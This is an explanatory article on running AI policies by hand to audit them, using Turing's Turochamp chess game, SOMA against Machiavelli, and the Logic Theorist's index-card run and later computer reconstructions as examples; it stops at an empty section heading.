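# Running an AI policy by hand to audit its behavior

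## What running a policy by hand involves

In artificial intelligence, a policy is a rule that maps each situation a system can meet to an action or an output. A programmer may write the rule, as with the early chess programs, or a computer may learn it from data, as with today's language models. Computers normally run policies, and do so far too fast for anyone to watch. A person can also carry out a policy's steps with pencil and paper, by following the record of a run line by line, or by standing in for one part of a program. All of these methods are called hand execution.

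People have run policies by hand since at least 1948, at first because they had a program but no machine to run it on, and later to teach and to look for faults. An auditor can instead use automated evaluation, a machine-scored test that runs a policy on many inputs and records the results. Automated evaluation is faster and covers far more inputs, but a person running the policy by hand sees every step. Hand execution is worth the effort only if it sometimes reveals failures that automated evaluation misses and doesn't mislead the person doing it too often.

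### Two small policies

Take noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), with the squares numbered 1 to 9, row by row from the top left. A policy for the second player, who places noughts, can be this short:

1. If a square completes a line of three noughts, take it.
2. Otherwise, if a square would complete a line of three crosses, take it.
3. Otherwise, take the center if it is free.
4. Otherwise, take a free corner.
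5. Otherwise, take any free square.

Where a step allows several squares, the player takes the one with the lowest number, so every position has exactly one answer.

A few minutes with a pencil are enough to find a game that this sensible-looking policy loses. Cross opens in corner 1 and nought takes the center. Cross takes the opposite corner, 9. Steps 1 to 3 don't apply, so step 4 sends nought to corner 3. Cross then takes 7, which blocks nought's diagonal and threatens two lines at once, through 4 and through 8. Nought can block only one of them, so cross wins. The fault is in step 4, because a side square at that point would have forced cross to respond and saved the game. An opponent who placed crosses at random would beat the policy this way in about 1 game in 236.

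A neural network uses arithmetic in place of this policy's written steps. For example, a small cart might have two sensors that measure the nearness of an obstacle and the cart's speed, each as a number between 0 and 1. Its network has two units, "brake" and "roll on", and the cart takes the action whose unit has the higher output. To compute its output, each unit multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products, adds a number called the bias, and replaces a negative result with zero, a step called ReLU (rectified linear unit). *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026), a primer, teaches the same calculation.

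Say the brake unit has weights of 2 for nearness and 3 for speed, with a bias of −2. For an obstacle at 0.5 and a speed of 0.8, its output is

2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.8 − 2 = 1.4

The "roll on" unit has weights of −1 and −1 and a bias of 2, which gives

−1 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.8 + 2 = 0.7

The cart brakes. A forward pass means working through all the units in order, from the inputs to the final output. This one took four multiplications.

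If the obstacle is right against the cart (1.0) and the cart is creeping forward at 0.1, the brake unit gives 2 + 0.3 − 2 = 0.3 and the other unit gives −1 − 0.1 + 2 = 0.9, so the cart rolls into the obstacle. A crash test would also have caught this failure, but writing out the sum shows why it happens. The brake unit's bias cancels the whole contribution of nearness, so at low speed almost nothing is left to favor braking.

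Language models are policies in the same sense. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses "model" and "policy" interchangeably. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The forward pass gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The computer then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. To draw at random, a person running the model by hand needs a source of randomness, such as dice, and two correct runs on the same text can produce different results.

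### Paper simulation, tracing and human emulation

Hand execution comes in three forms, and they leave quite different things for a person to inspect.

Paper simulation means executing a whole policy by hand on a given input and writing down every intermediate value. Rai (2026), in *Transformers With Pencil*, does this for one block of a transformer, the network design behind current language models. The input is two words, "cat" and "sat", each represented by a row of four numbers. Rai rescales the rows and computes how much each word should draw on itself and on the other ("cat" draws 26.9% on itself and 73.1% on "sat"). Rai then mixes the rows in those proportions and passes the result through three more grids of weights to get four output numbers per word. The reader can trace how any number in the calculation was produced.

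Such a run still needs to be checked for fidelity, meaning how closely its steps and outputs match those of the policy itself. Rai's weights are small, tidy numbers that nobody trained, so the page demonstrates a procedure but contains no learned behavior to audit. The procedure also differs from that of a GPT-style model, which writes text from left to right and prevents each word from drawing on later ones. Rai explains this restriction near the end but doesn't apply it in the worked example. If it had been applied, "cat" would have drawn 100% on itself, and all four output numbers for that word would have been different.

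In tracing, a machine does the arithmetic and records the run, and a person reads the record step by step. Jubair and Yeh (2026), in *The Architect*, built a tool that lays out a small network in an Excel workbook, with each intermediate value in its own cell as a live formula. A user can click on an output and follow the cell references back to a particular input and weight. The layout also shows some training faults, such as a ReLU unit whose sum has gone negative, which makes both its output and the gradient that would correct its weights zero. Of 82 students who received an assignment with the tool, 76 handed in workbooks, and some added their own charts. That suggests people can use it, though Jubair and Yeh ran no controlled test of whether it improves learning or debugging. They say the approach fails when the grids of numbers become too large to inspect, when recalculation becomes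 slow, or when a network's structure doesn't fit the layout. The tool does not yet handle attention, the step in which words draw on one another, so it cannot trace even Rai's two-word example.

In human emulation, people act as the parts of a program or carry out its strategy themselves. *Innovative Tangible Interactive Games for Enhancing Artificial Intelligence Knowledge and Literacy* (2025) describes a classroom version in which each pupil is a unit and raises a hand when the incoming signal reaches a threshold. In the example round, the teacher holds up a red card and a pupil in a red shirt raises a hand. A second pupil multiplies that signal by 1, falls short of the threshold of 2, and does nothing. A third multiplies it by 2 and raises a hand. The signal stops further on, and the last pupil's hand stays down although the card was red. Anyone in the room can see where the signal stopped,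 but each pupil knows only their own calculation, and there is no written record unless someone keeps one.

Playing out a strategy is an even looser way to run a policy by hand. In *AI Unplugged* (2026), university students work through the steps of AI algorithms with paper, pencil and physical objects, then explain their reasoning. They learn the mathematics and program an agent in Python only afterwards. That order makes sense for teaching, but it is risky for an audit because a student who solves a puzzle may have used common sense that the algorithm lacks.

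### Turing's paper machine

The British mathematician Alan Turing described a "paper machine" in "Intelligent Machinery", a report he wrote for Britain's National Physical Laboratory in 1948 that was first published in 1968. A paper machine is a person with paper, pencil and a set of written rules, who follows the rules exactly and so produces the same results as a computing machine. Turing had already tried the idea in a game of chess against an opponent in another room, according to *Turing's First Imitation Game* (Temtsin and Bartneck, 2026).

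The important part of running a policy by hand is following its rules exactly. When Turing wrote about human computers, "computer" was still a job title for people who did calculations. In a passage that *La machine α* (2013) reproduces, he wrote of the rules that the human computer "has no authority to deviate from them in any detail". *La machine α* points out that this assumes a single person does the calculation, no pages are torn from the rule book, and nobody walks past with a cup of coffee or a leaking pen. Temtsin and Bartneck note that, according to Turing's 1948 report, people approximate a machine only while they concentrate and shut out distractions.

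A paper machine also needs a specification, a written statement of what the policy is supposed to do at each step, which must leave no choices to the person running it. Without the tie-break, step 4 of the noughts-and-crosses policy would be just to take a free corner. Two people could then follow the policy faithfully and play different games, and a good player would tend to pick the better corner without noticing the choice, making the hand run look stronger than the program. A neural network's weights, by contrast, determine every step of the arithmetic but don't specify what the network ought to do. A person can compute the cart's output perfectly and still need another source to know that carts should stop at obstacles.

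### What it costs and what it can catch

Three calculations give a sense of scale. They are illustrations with round assumptions, not measurements of anyone's work.

Computing a single token by hand would take decades, even for a small language model. A forward pass takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026). The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters (weights and biases together), as mathemakitten noted in *Add note that this is the smallest version of the model*, a proposed edit to the model's public description. At ten seconds per multiplication, one output token would take 1.24 billion seconds, or about 39 years of nonstop work. Someone working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about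 170 years. These estimates leave out the additions and the extra work of attention. They also assume that someone has already processed the earlier tokens in the text, each of which would take about 39 years of nonstop work.

Many of the multiplications within a layer are independent, so people can share them, but 1,000 people would still need about two weeks of continuous work to finish the token, even if handing the numbers around took no time. Rai's two-word block would need only around 200 multiplications, or a little over half an hour of work, even if every grid were full of untidy numbers. Paper simulation is practical for networks of about that size. For anything like a language model, a person has to work on a fragment, such as a circuit, the small part of a neural network that carries out one behavior.

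A person who makes independent errors on 1% of steps has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing 100 steps without one. For the GPT-2 token, a 50% chance of finishing without an error would require no more than about one error in 180 million multiplications.

Real slips are easy to find. Donner and colleagues calculate scores for "Dog" and "Human" from three features of a picture, and one term of the Dog sum uses 9.8 instead of 0.98. The printed total is 3.596, but the printed terms add up to 3.626, or 3.185 with the decimal point corrected. In the Human sum, two of the weights are swapped compared with the explanation just above it. These errors don't change the answer, because the Dog score falls short of its threshold of 5 on any of these figures and the Human score easily passes its threshold of 9.

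Such slips matter to an auditor, though not to someone who only wants the answer, because the auditor works by hand to get the intermediate values. Here, several of those values are wrong even though the answer is correct. Checks along the way catch some errors. After three of the four rescalings, Rai confirms that the four numbers add up to zero. This check would expose a wrong average but not a wrong divisor, because numbers that add up to zero still do after they are all divided by the same number.

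The third calculation, on sampling, counts most against hand execution. If a policy fails on 1 input in 1,000 and the tester draws inputs at random, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 2% for 20 hand runs and about 95% for 3,000 automated runs. A person would also need 3,000 runs to reach 95%. At half an hour each, for a policy the size of Rai's toy, that would take 1,500 hours, or most of a working year.

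So hand execution cannot compete as a way of sampling behavior, even with better training or more patience. Any value it has for an audit must come from showing how an output arises. This could be useful for two reasons. First, the 95% figure assumes that the scoring program recognizes the failure when it happens, but a program that checks only final answers will pass a right answer reached by faulty steps. Second, a person who can see the steps doesn't have to draw inputs at random. Someone who reads step 4 of the noughts-and-crosses policy can ask when a corner would be a bad move and go straight to the losing game, instead of waiting for the one random game in 236.

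Both reasons depend on the person understanding what the steps add up to, and toy examples make that look easier than it probably is. The evidence from real hand runs has to answer four questions:

- Did the person carry out the policy itself, or a simplified or silently improved version of it?
- How much time did the run take, and how large a policy could anyone manage?
- Did going through the steps leave people able to predict what the policy would do next (researchers call a model simulatable when a person can work out its output unaided in reasonable time), or did it only make them feel that they could?
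- Which failures did the hand run bring to light, and would an automated evaluation have found them anyway?

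## Chess programs played on paper, 1948–1961

Some of the earliest hand runs were games of chess. They are unusually easy to check because the rules and game scores survive, and programmers have since run the same rules on computers to see whether the person working by hand followed them.

Turing devised his program, Turochamp, with the economist David Champernowne in the late summer of 1948. Champernowne's wife, a beginner at chess, played against it and lost. Turing later began coding it for a computer at Manchester University but never finished. In 1952 he ran it by hand against a colleague, Alick Glennie. Turing's essay *Chess* (1953) gives the program's rules and the moves of that game.

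### Turochamp's rules

The program plays White and picks the move that leads to the best balance of material. If several moves tie, it picks the one with the highest "position-play value", a score for how well White's pieces are placed.

Turing valued a pawn at 1 point, a knight at 3, a bishop at 3½, a rook at 5 and a queen at 10. He divided White's total by Black's instead of subtracting, to encourage White to exchange pieces when ahead. With 20 points against 15, the ratio is 1.33. If each side then loses a rook, the ratio rises to 1.5, while the difference stays at 5.

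To find the material balance, the person running the program looks at every White move and every Black reply. Chess programmers call this a two-ply search, a ply being one move by one side. After that, the person follows only "considerable" moves: recaptures, captures of an undefended piece, captures of a more valuable piece by a less valuable one, and checkmates. Either side may also decline to capture after the first two plies and let the material count as it stands. When a position has no considerable moves left, it is "dead", and the person adds up its material. Programmers now call this a quiescence search, because it follows captures until the position is quiet. The person then works back up the line of moves, assuming that White always picks the highest value and Black the lowest.

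The position-play value has these parts:

- **Mobility:** for the queen and each rook, bishop and knight, the square root of the number of moves it can make, with a capture counting as two moves.
- **Defense:** 1.0 for each rook, bishop or knight that has a defender, and another 0.5 if it has two.
- **King:** the square root of the number of moves it can make, minus the square root of the number a queen would have on the same square. The second figure measures how exposed the king is.
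- **Castling:** 1.0 for keeping the right to castle, 1.0 more if White could castle next move, and 1.0 more for castling.
- **Pawns:** 0.2 for each rank advanced, and 0.3 if a piece other than a pawn defends the pawn.
- **Threats:** 1.0 for threatening checkmate and 0.5 for giving check.

Turing rounded the square roots to one decimal place. He scored position-play only on the position right after White's move, to keep the work down.

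### The game against Glennie

Turing described Glennie as a weak player who did not know the system. Glennie won in 29 moves. On move 29, White's queen took a pawn, and a black rook then pinned the queen to the white king.

Accounts differ on how long each move took. *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"* (Friedel and Kasparov, 2017) gives "more than half an hour" in one place and fifteen to twenty minutes in another. *A Checkered Past* (2019), a master's thesis on early game-playing programs, also gives half an hour. The whole game therefore took Turing about 7 to 15 hours.

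Running the program by hand gave Turing a useful diagnosis. He wrote that it was "quite defenceless" against forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once. The two-ply search ends after Black's reply, even if that reply creates a fork. If White then has no considerable capture, the rules treat the position as dead and count both attacked pieces as safe. An automated evaluation would have shown that the program kept losing pieces, but someone would still have had to work out why.

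Turing also called two pawn moves, h4 on move 7 and a4 on move 8, "most inappropriate" from a positional point of view. (The letters a to h label the columns from White's left, and the numbers 1 to 8 label the rows from White's side.) These moves are good evidence that he was following the rules, because a player using his own judgment would have avoided them. His scores for them are also correct. The move h4 earns 0.4 for the pawn's advance and 0.7 for the extra freedom of the rook behind it, for the total of 1.1 that he wrote down.

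### The first move

Turing opened with e4, moving the pawn in front of the king two squares. He scored it 4.2 and added an asterisk, which meant that "every other move had a lower position-play value". The asterisk is wrong, because moving the same pawn one square, to e3, scores 4.4.

No captures are in sight on move 1, so material is level and position-play determines the choice of move. The table shows how much each move adds to White's score.

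| Part of the score | e4 | e3 |
|---|---|---|
| Queen gains 4 moves | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| King's bishop gains 5 moves | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| King's knight has 3 moves instead of 2 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| King gains 1 move | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| King's exposure (a queen on its square would have 2 moves after e4, 1 after e3) | −1.4 | −1.0 |
| Pawn's advance | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Pawn loses its defense by a piece | −0.3 | −0.3 |
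| **Total** | **4.2** | **4.4** |

Playing e3 instead of e4 scores 0.2 less for the pawn but loses 0.4 less for king safety. Turing's figure for e4 is correct, so he knew how to calculate the score. Mathias Feist, who programmed a modern version of Turochamp, thinks Turing never calculated it for e3. Feist believes that Turing knew as a chess player that king safety hardly matters at the start, saw that e3 scored less for the pawn, assumed that everything else was equal, and dismissed the move.

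Friedel and Kasparov compare such shortcuts to alpha-beta pruning, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whose Logic Theorist was also first run by hand, developed a few years later. The comparison is too generous to Turing's shortcut, because skipping e3 changed the choice of move. Alpha-beta pruning skips a line of play only after the program has shown that the line cannot affect that choice.

Turing must have judged many replies at a glance. He estimated in his essay that a person needs 45 seconds to count 30 moves in a position. If White has 30 moves and Black has 30 replies to each, just counting the replies takes 30 × 45 seconds, or 22½ minutes. That is longer than the lower estimate of his time per move and would take up most of the higher one. Judging at a glance is usually safe for a reply that captures nothing, but it replaces part of the policy with the person's own skill, and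 readers can't tell from the game score where this happened.

### The reconstructions

In 2004, Feist programmed Turochamp for the German chess software company ChessBase. His program did not reproduce Turing's game. Friedel and Kasparov say that it deviated in ten places, but the annotated game in the same article shows eleven. They also say that the program chose a different move 4, which the annotated game does not show. After weeks of checking, the team consulted the computer chess pioneer Ken Thompson, who wrote a version from his own reading of the rules. It produced "most" of the same deviations, according to the 2017 article, though Friedel later said that it "duplicated" them.

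A third program, PyTuroChamp, differs from Turing on 12 of the 29 moves. The project's page *Comparison to historical games* lists these differences and reports 11 for the ChessBase program. Both programs differ from Turing on only seven of the same moves, and they choose the same replacement for four of those. Both match his move 13 times, including the odd pawn moves h4 and a4.

Five moves show the range of disagreement (B, N, R and Q stand for bishop, knight, rook and queen, and x marks a capture):

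| Move | Turing | ChessBase's program | PyTuroChamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e4 | e3 | e3 |
| 5 | Bd2 | Bg5 | Bd2 |
| 15 | Rg1 | Nb1 | castles |
| 17 | Bb5 | Bc4 | Bc4 |
| 29 | Qxd6 | Rdg1 | Qxd6 |

### Turing, the rules or the program?

A mismatch like this has at least three possible causes: the person slipped, the specification allows more than one reading, or the new program has a bug. People who knew Turing thought human error was the most likely. Donald Michie, who had worked with Turing at the wartime codebreaking center Bletchley Park, told Friedel to look for the bug "in Alan Turing", who cared about the general principle and not the details. Champernowne wrote that he and Turing had been "a bit slapdash" and must have made a number of slips.

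This testimony is weaker than it looks, and the moves themselves are better evidence. Michie was describing Turing's character half a century later. Friedel and Kasparov apply Champernowne's remark to the 1952 game, but the letter, quoted at length in Jack Copeland's introduction to *Chess*, is about the 1948 trial.

**Slips by Turing.** Turing's clearest slip, after the one on move 1, came on move 5, when he moved a bishop to d2. Black can then take the knight on c3 with a bishop, White recaptures, and Black's knight takes the pawn on e4, which has lost its only defender. White loses 4 points of material and gains 3½. Turing's rules require the search to follow all of these captures. In his note on move 15, he rejects castling because of almost the same sequence (bishop takes knight, bishop recaptures, queen takes pawn), so he knew how the rule worked but missed it on move 5. ChessBase's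 choice, Bg5, avoids the loss because Black's knight can no longer move without exposing the queen. But PyTuroChamp also plays Bd2, so a program's agreement with a hand run doesn't prove that the hand run was right.

Turing's recorded scores help to locate smaller errors. For move 3, the typescript of his essay gives 3.1, while Friedel and Kasparov give 2.6, which is the correct score under the rules. The half-point difference is the bonus that White's knight on c3 loses when the pawn on d2, one of its two defenders, moves away. Forgetting to subtract that bonus gives 3.1, so this is probably the mistake in the typescript.

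Friedel suggested that Turing tired after about move 15. This fits the results from ChessBase's program, whose play differs from his on 2 of the first 14 moves and 9 of the last 15. But the positions also became more complicated, which gives an ambiguous rule or a bug more chances to affect the move. From move 21, the typescript also differs from the published game, ending in checkmate instead of the loss of a queen. Both programs' makers used the published version, and four of ChessBase's eleven mismatches and five of PyTuroChamp's twelve come from move 21 onward.

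The most important part of the specification is the depth of the search. Turing's essay specifies two plies plus considerable moves, and PyTuroChamp follows that, but Friedel and Kasparov write of a "prescribed three-ply search". The difference probably explains the lost queen on move 29. A two-ply search stops after White takes the pawn and Black pins the queen. White has no considerable capture at that point, so the queen still counts for 10 points and White appears to have won a pawn. A third ply would make the program try White's next moves and find that none of them saves the queen. PyTuroChamp makes the same blunder as Turing, and ChessBase's program avoids it. Turing therefore seems to have followed his rule correctly and lost the queen because the rule was bad.

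The capture rule also has two versions. Champernowne remembered following captures until no more were possible, and following checks and forcing moves further. The rule in Turing's essay is narrower and leaves out many captures of defended pieces. Friedel and Kasparov quote Champernowne's version when they criticize Turing's play against Glennie, although Champernowne was describing the 1948 program and admitted that his memory of it was poor.

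**The re-run.** Reconstructions have faults of their own. Friedel and Kasparov explain why ChessBase's program would prefer a pawn capture, dxe5, on move 4 to Turing's Nf3. By their sums, Nf3 improves White's position by 0.8 and the capture by 1.1. But they add credit for changes to Black's pawns and Black's king safety, which Turing's rules don't count, and they leave out the bonuses for defended pieces. Under the published rules, Nf3 comes to:

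−0.7 (queen) + 0.7 (knight) + 1.0 (rook) + 0.5 (second defender for the knight) + 0.5 (second defender for the bishop) = 2.0

Turing wrote 2.0. The capture earns only 0.8, so on this move he was right and the people checking him were wrong.

The PyTuroChamp page also reports a suspected bug in ChessBase's program. In a 2012 game against former world champion Garry Kasparov, the program moved a knight to h3 on move 3. Andre Adrian objected, according to the page, that the knight would have more mobility on f3. The move is suspicious but doesn't prove there is a bug, because material comes before mobility in Turing's rules, and PyTuroChamp itself would have moved a pawn instead.

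PyTuroChamp also departs from the essay. According to the project's *Engine descriptions*, it normally subtracts Black's material from White's instead of dividing. This affects one move of the Glennie game, move 17, where the program plays Bc4 with subtraction and h5 with division. The two programs therefore no longer both play Bc4 when PyTuroChamp uses Turing's formula.

Agreement between the two programs still makes a simple coding bug less likely, because Feist and Thompson were unlikely to make the same typing error. But both worked from the same text, and two careful readers can fill a gap in it or misread it in the same way. Thompson's program also gives little evidence about the moves where it differed from ChessBase's, and the article doesn't list those moves. The case against Turing's first move is strong because anyone can add up the seven numbers, whether or not the programs agree.

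### SOMA against Machiavelli

Turing had meant to play Turochamp against Machiavelli, a program that Michie and Shaun Wylie devised in 1948, but the game never took place. Machiavelli eventually played SOMA, the Smith One-Move Analyzer, which the biologist John Maynard Smith designed without knowing how Machiavelli worked. According to a history of computer chess cited in the forum discussion *SOMA* (Carey, 2009), people worked out both sides' moves by hand, and Maynard Smith and Michie published the game in *New Scientist* in 1961.

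SOMA is much cheaper to run than Turochamp. It considers each of its own legal moves but doesn't search Black's replies, and a move took about five minutes, according to the article's text in the Chessprogramming wiki's *SOMA*. The score has three main parts:

- **Material:** a pawn counts 10, a knight or bishop 30, a rook 50, a queen 90 and a king 1,000.
- **Square control:** each square that a piece attacks counts 1, or 2 if it is one of the four in the center, or 3 if it is next to the enemy king.
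- **Swap-off value:** an estimate of what a player would lose if both sides made sensible captures on a square. A knight that a pawn defends and a knight and a bishop attack has a swap-off value of 10, because its owner would lose a knight and a pawn for a knight.

SOMA uses its swap-off rule instead of a search. If several enemy pieces are in danger, the scoring assumes that the opponent will save the most valuable one, so SOMA adds the second-highest swap-off value, plus 5 for each of the others. For its own pieces in danger, it subtracts the highest value and 5 for each of the others. SOMA can therefore create a fork but, like Turochamp, cannot detect an opponent's fork before it happens.

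The game ended in an agreed draw after 28 moves. On move 23, Machiavelli, playing Black, missed a strong bishop check on h2 that would also have opened a black rook's line to the white rook on d5. Maynard Smith and Michie worked out how SOMA would have scored the check. It puts the white king and rook in danger, which adds 50 + 5 = 55, but Black's bishop is also in danger, which subtracts 30. The total of 25, excluding square control, is higher than for any other move, so SOMA would have played it. Running a second policy by hand on the same position let them attribute Machiavelli's mistake to its weaker handling of tactics, which they could not have learned from the game's result alone.

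The PyTuroChamp project later programmed SOMA and compared its choices with the published game. *Comparison to historical games* reports that eight of SOMA's 28 moves differed even in the best match among runs that vary at random. SOMA tosses a coin when moves tie, as on its opening move, where e3, e4 and two knight moves all score 8. If nobody records the tosses, a later reader can't tell whether a differing move came from a different toss or a mistake.

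The published rules are also incomplete. On move 2, the hand run advanced a pawn to d4, whereas the program moves its queen to g4, where it controls far more squares. SOMA's rule against leaving pieces where an advancing pawn could threaten them might explain the hand run's choice, since Black could immediately attack a queen on g4 with a pawn. But the article doesn't give the rule a numerical value, so no one can calculate whether it would change the move.

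### What a hand run needs to count as evidence

The first of three requirements these games suggest is a complete specification, written before the run starts. For chess, this includes the search depth and which captures to follow. Gaps will still turn up during play, and the person running the program can write down how they interpreted each one so that anyone checking the run later can use the same interpretation.

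The second is a record of intermediate values, including those for rejected moves. Turing usually wrote one number per move, and sometimes an asterisk. That was enough to trace a half-point error on move 3 more than seventy years later, but not to show whether he had ever scored e3. A list of all 20 scores for the first move would have shown either 4.4 or a blank for e3. Coin tosses and other random choices belong in the same record.

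The third is a second executor, who works from the same written rules without seeing the first one's moves. When the two disagree, they can compare their records to find the first step where the numbers differ. For the Glennie game this would have taken another 7 to 15 hours, whereas ChessBase's program needs less than five milliseconds a move. But a program adjusted to fit the hand run no longer provides an independent check. PyTuroChamp's 12 disagreements come from the settings that matched Turing's game best. Turning on a bonus for advanced pieces, which Turing's rules never contained, can make the program open with e4.

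## Programs acted out by people, 1956–1966

Turing worked through his chess program alone, and he used his own judgment when he dismissed moves without scoring them. In 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave each part of a program to a different person to act out. Their program, the Logic Theorist, searches for proofs in symbolic logic. They designed it with the programmer Cliff Shaw in 1955 and 1956, and some people regard it as the first artificial intelligence program.

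### How the Logic Theorist looks for a proof

The theorems come from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell set out to derive mathematics from logic. Chapter 2 covers statements built from "not" (¬), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→), where p → q is shorthand for ¬p ∨ q. The program starts with five axioms, such as (p ∨ p) → p. *Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026) describes the program's three methods for reaching a theorem.

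Substitution replaces the variables of a known theorem with other expressions until the result matches the goal. Theorem 2.01 is (p → ¬p) → ¬p. Replacing p with ¬p in the axiom above gives (¬p ∨ ¬p) → ¬p, and the definition turns ¬p ∨ ¬p into p → ¬p, which completes the proof.

Detachment works backward. If the goal is B and the program knows a theorem of the form A → B, it only has to prove A. For theorem 2.55, ¬p → ((p ∨ q) → q), the steps are:

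1. Rewrite the goal with the definition, as ¬¬p ∨ (¬(p ∨ q) ∨ q).
2. Find an axiom whose right-hand side has that shape: (A ∨ (B ∨ C)) → (B ∨ (A ∨ C)), with ¬(p ∨ q) for A, ¬¬p for B and q for C.
3. Take the left-hand side as the new problem: ¬(p ∨ q) ∨ (¬¬p ∨ q).
4. Recognize this as theorem 2.53, (p ∨ q) → (¬p → q), written without arrows.

Chaining joins two implications, so that A → B and B → C give A → C. For example, p → (p ∨ p) and (p ∨ p) → p together give p → p.

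Detachment and chaining usually leave a subproblem, which may lead to more subproblems, so the search needs a limit. The 1956 version counts its attempts to prove subproblems by substitution and stops accepting new subproblems once the count passes 50, so it may fail to prove a true theorem. Newell and Simon's 1956 report, *The Logic Theory Machine*, contrasts these heuristic methods, which resemble human problem-solving, with the systematic algorithms computers ordinarily used.

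### The run with index cards

Simon described an early run in his memoir *Models of My Life*, in a passage that *The Primal Scene of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduces. He and Newell wrote the rules for each subroutine, a part of a program that other parts can call on, in English on index cards. They wrote the contents of the program's memories, including the axioms, on other cards. One evening in January 1956, at the business school where Simon taught, they gathered his wife, the couple's three children, aged 9, 11 and 13, and some graduate students, and gave each person a card. Those with subroutine cards carried out their subroutine when the routine one level above called it, and those with memory cards supplied the contents on request.

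Simon called the card run "a computer constructed of human components" and wrote that the group proved the theorems he and Newell set. He compared the participants to the slave boy in Plato's *Meno*, who reaches a result in geometry by answering Socrates's questions. Readers of Plato still argue about how much of the answer comes from the boy and how much from the questions. It is similarly unclear how much of the proof came from the cards and how much from the people holding them.

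Dividing the program up should have made shortcuts like Turing's harder, because a child with one subroutine couldn't easily see where the whole proof was heading. But anyone could still improvise where their own card left a gap, and Simon's account gives no theorems, timings or intermediate results that would let a later reader check whether anyone did.

The cards must also have been much coarser than computer instructions. In an earlier paper, also called *Executable Archaeology*, Shrager (2026) ran a 1963 version of the program, which took 5,579 machine cycles to prove theorem 2.01. At ten seconds a cycle, a person would need about 15½ hours to prove this theorem, one of the easiest in the chapter. The group proved several theorems in an evening, so a sentence or two on a card probably covered what takes a computer many steps. A person can follow "Replace p with this expression" as written,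 but a computer program must also specify exactly when to stop.

### Running the 1956 program on a computer

Newell and Simon also wrote the program out as roughly 300 instructions in a notation they called the Logic Language, for a machine that existed only on paper. In May 1956, shortly before publishing the listing, they wrote that hand simulation suggested the program would prove the theorems of chapter 2. Moews and Shrager quote them as calling the program "completely specified", but Shrager's earlier paper has "essentially specified", which fits the published listing better.

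A revised version of the program, written in another language, produced its first proof on a computer in August 1956. David Moews has since got the original listing to run on a computer, and he and Shrager reported the results in 2026. They think that only people had probably run the original before then.

Moews had to make many small repairs first. The listing used one instruction without defining it, though its purpose was obvious. Newell and Simon seemed to have defined another instruction under one name and used it under a different one. They had openly left some processes informal, so Moews made up instructions for those. He also rewrote parts of the chaining method, mostly because expressions in storage stopped matching the copies the program was working on.

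The first serious fault was in substitution. Suppose the program has to put p ∨ q for p in the axiom (p ∨ p) → p. A person changes each p once, gets ((p ∨ q) ∨ (p ∨ q)) → (p ∨ q), and stops. A routine that keeps replacing p for as long as it finds one never stops, because every replacement brings in a new p:

p
p ∨ q
(p ∨ q) ∨ q
((p ∨ q) ∨ q) ∨ q

The p in the axiom is a blank to fill in, but the p in p ∨ q is part of the statement to be proved and should not be replaced. If the axiom and the goal use the same letters, as they do in *Principia*, even theorem 2.01 can start the loop, because its proof substitutes ¬p for p. Moews corrected the fault by marking the variables of every subproblem as fixed, so that the routine could not replace them. Matching two expressions that both contain blanks requires unification, a more complicated method usually credited to a 1965 paper by John Alan Robinson.

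The published program also couldn't list the steps of a proof, only report that it had found one. Moews added instructions to print each step and wrote a separate program to put the steps in order. People running the program by hand would not have noticed the omission, because they could write down or remember the steps as they carried them out.

Once repaired, the program proved 40 of the first 52 theorems in the chapter. The version that ran on a computer in the 1950s proved 38. Both versions could use every earlier theorem, whether or not they had proved it. The difference of two means little, because Newell, Shaw and Simon had changed the program by then and don't seem to have published the limits on its search. The repaired version also failed to prove theorem 2.17, (¬q → ¬p) → (p → q), which the 1950s version had proved.

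If Newell and Simon meant in May 1956 that the program would prove every theorem in the chapter, they were wrong. It fails to prove 12 of the first 52 within its own search limit, and they later explained, with Shaw, that it could not prove theorem 2.13 at all. If they meant most of the theorems, they were right, but only about the repaired program.

### Repairs that nobody notices

Hand simulation had therefore given the program's authors confidence in it, even though the printed version could get stuck in a loop. The most likely explanation is that the people running it replaced each variable only once, as anyone who understands substitution would, although the text didn't tell them to.

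This is an inference that no surviving record of the hand runs confirms. The January group worked from cards written in English months before the listing appeared. The cards may have described substitution correctly, and Newell and Simon may have introduced the fault when they translated the rules into the Logic Language. Or the hand runs may have covered only cases where the loop doesn't arise, though that would be surprising if the letters overlapped.

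If the inference is right, it weakens two of the safeguards that the chess games suggest. A person can record how they interpreted an unclear rule only if they notice that it's unclear, and "replace p with p ∨ q" seems clear. A second person working independently would probably make the same repair, so their records would agree. A computer is a better check on this kind of gap because it can't fill the gap by inferring what the instruction is for.

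Someone still has to interpret the results when a computer runs the program. The 1963 version of the Logic Theorist, which Einar Stefferud developed as a teaching exercise, proved 16 of the 23 theorems in Shrager's run. Shrager judged this consistent with the original program's known behavior, but one of the 16 was theorem 2.13, p ∨ ¬¬¬p, which Newell, Shaw and Simon had said the program could not prove.

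Moews and Shrager later found the reason in Stefferud's chaining rule. "q or s" follows from "q or r" and "r implies s". Stefferud's program replaces r with s in the same way whatever connects q and r, including "if and only if", where the inference is invalid. When q and r are false and s is true, "q if and only if r" and "r implies s" are both true, but "q if and only if s" is false.

In 2.13 the connective happened to be "or", so the program reached a correct conclusion when it went from p ∨ ¬p and ¬p → ¬¬¬p to p ∨ ¬¬¬p. An automated evaluation that counted proofs would have scored this as a success. Moews and Shrager credit the 1963 version with 33 correct proofs out of 52 and put question marks against two more, including 2.13.

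Reading the steps was slow, however. Once Shrager's program stopped crashing, it produced thousands of lines of trace that might have been wrong. A search program is supposed to run into dead ends and back out of them, so Shrager had to follow the machine's state and the proof strategy at the same time to tell normal backtracking from a bug.

### A draughts program that nobody had run

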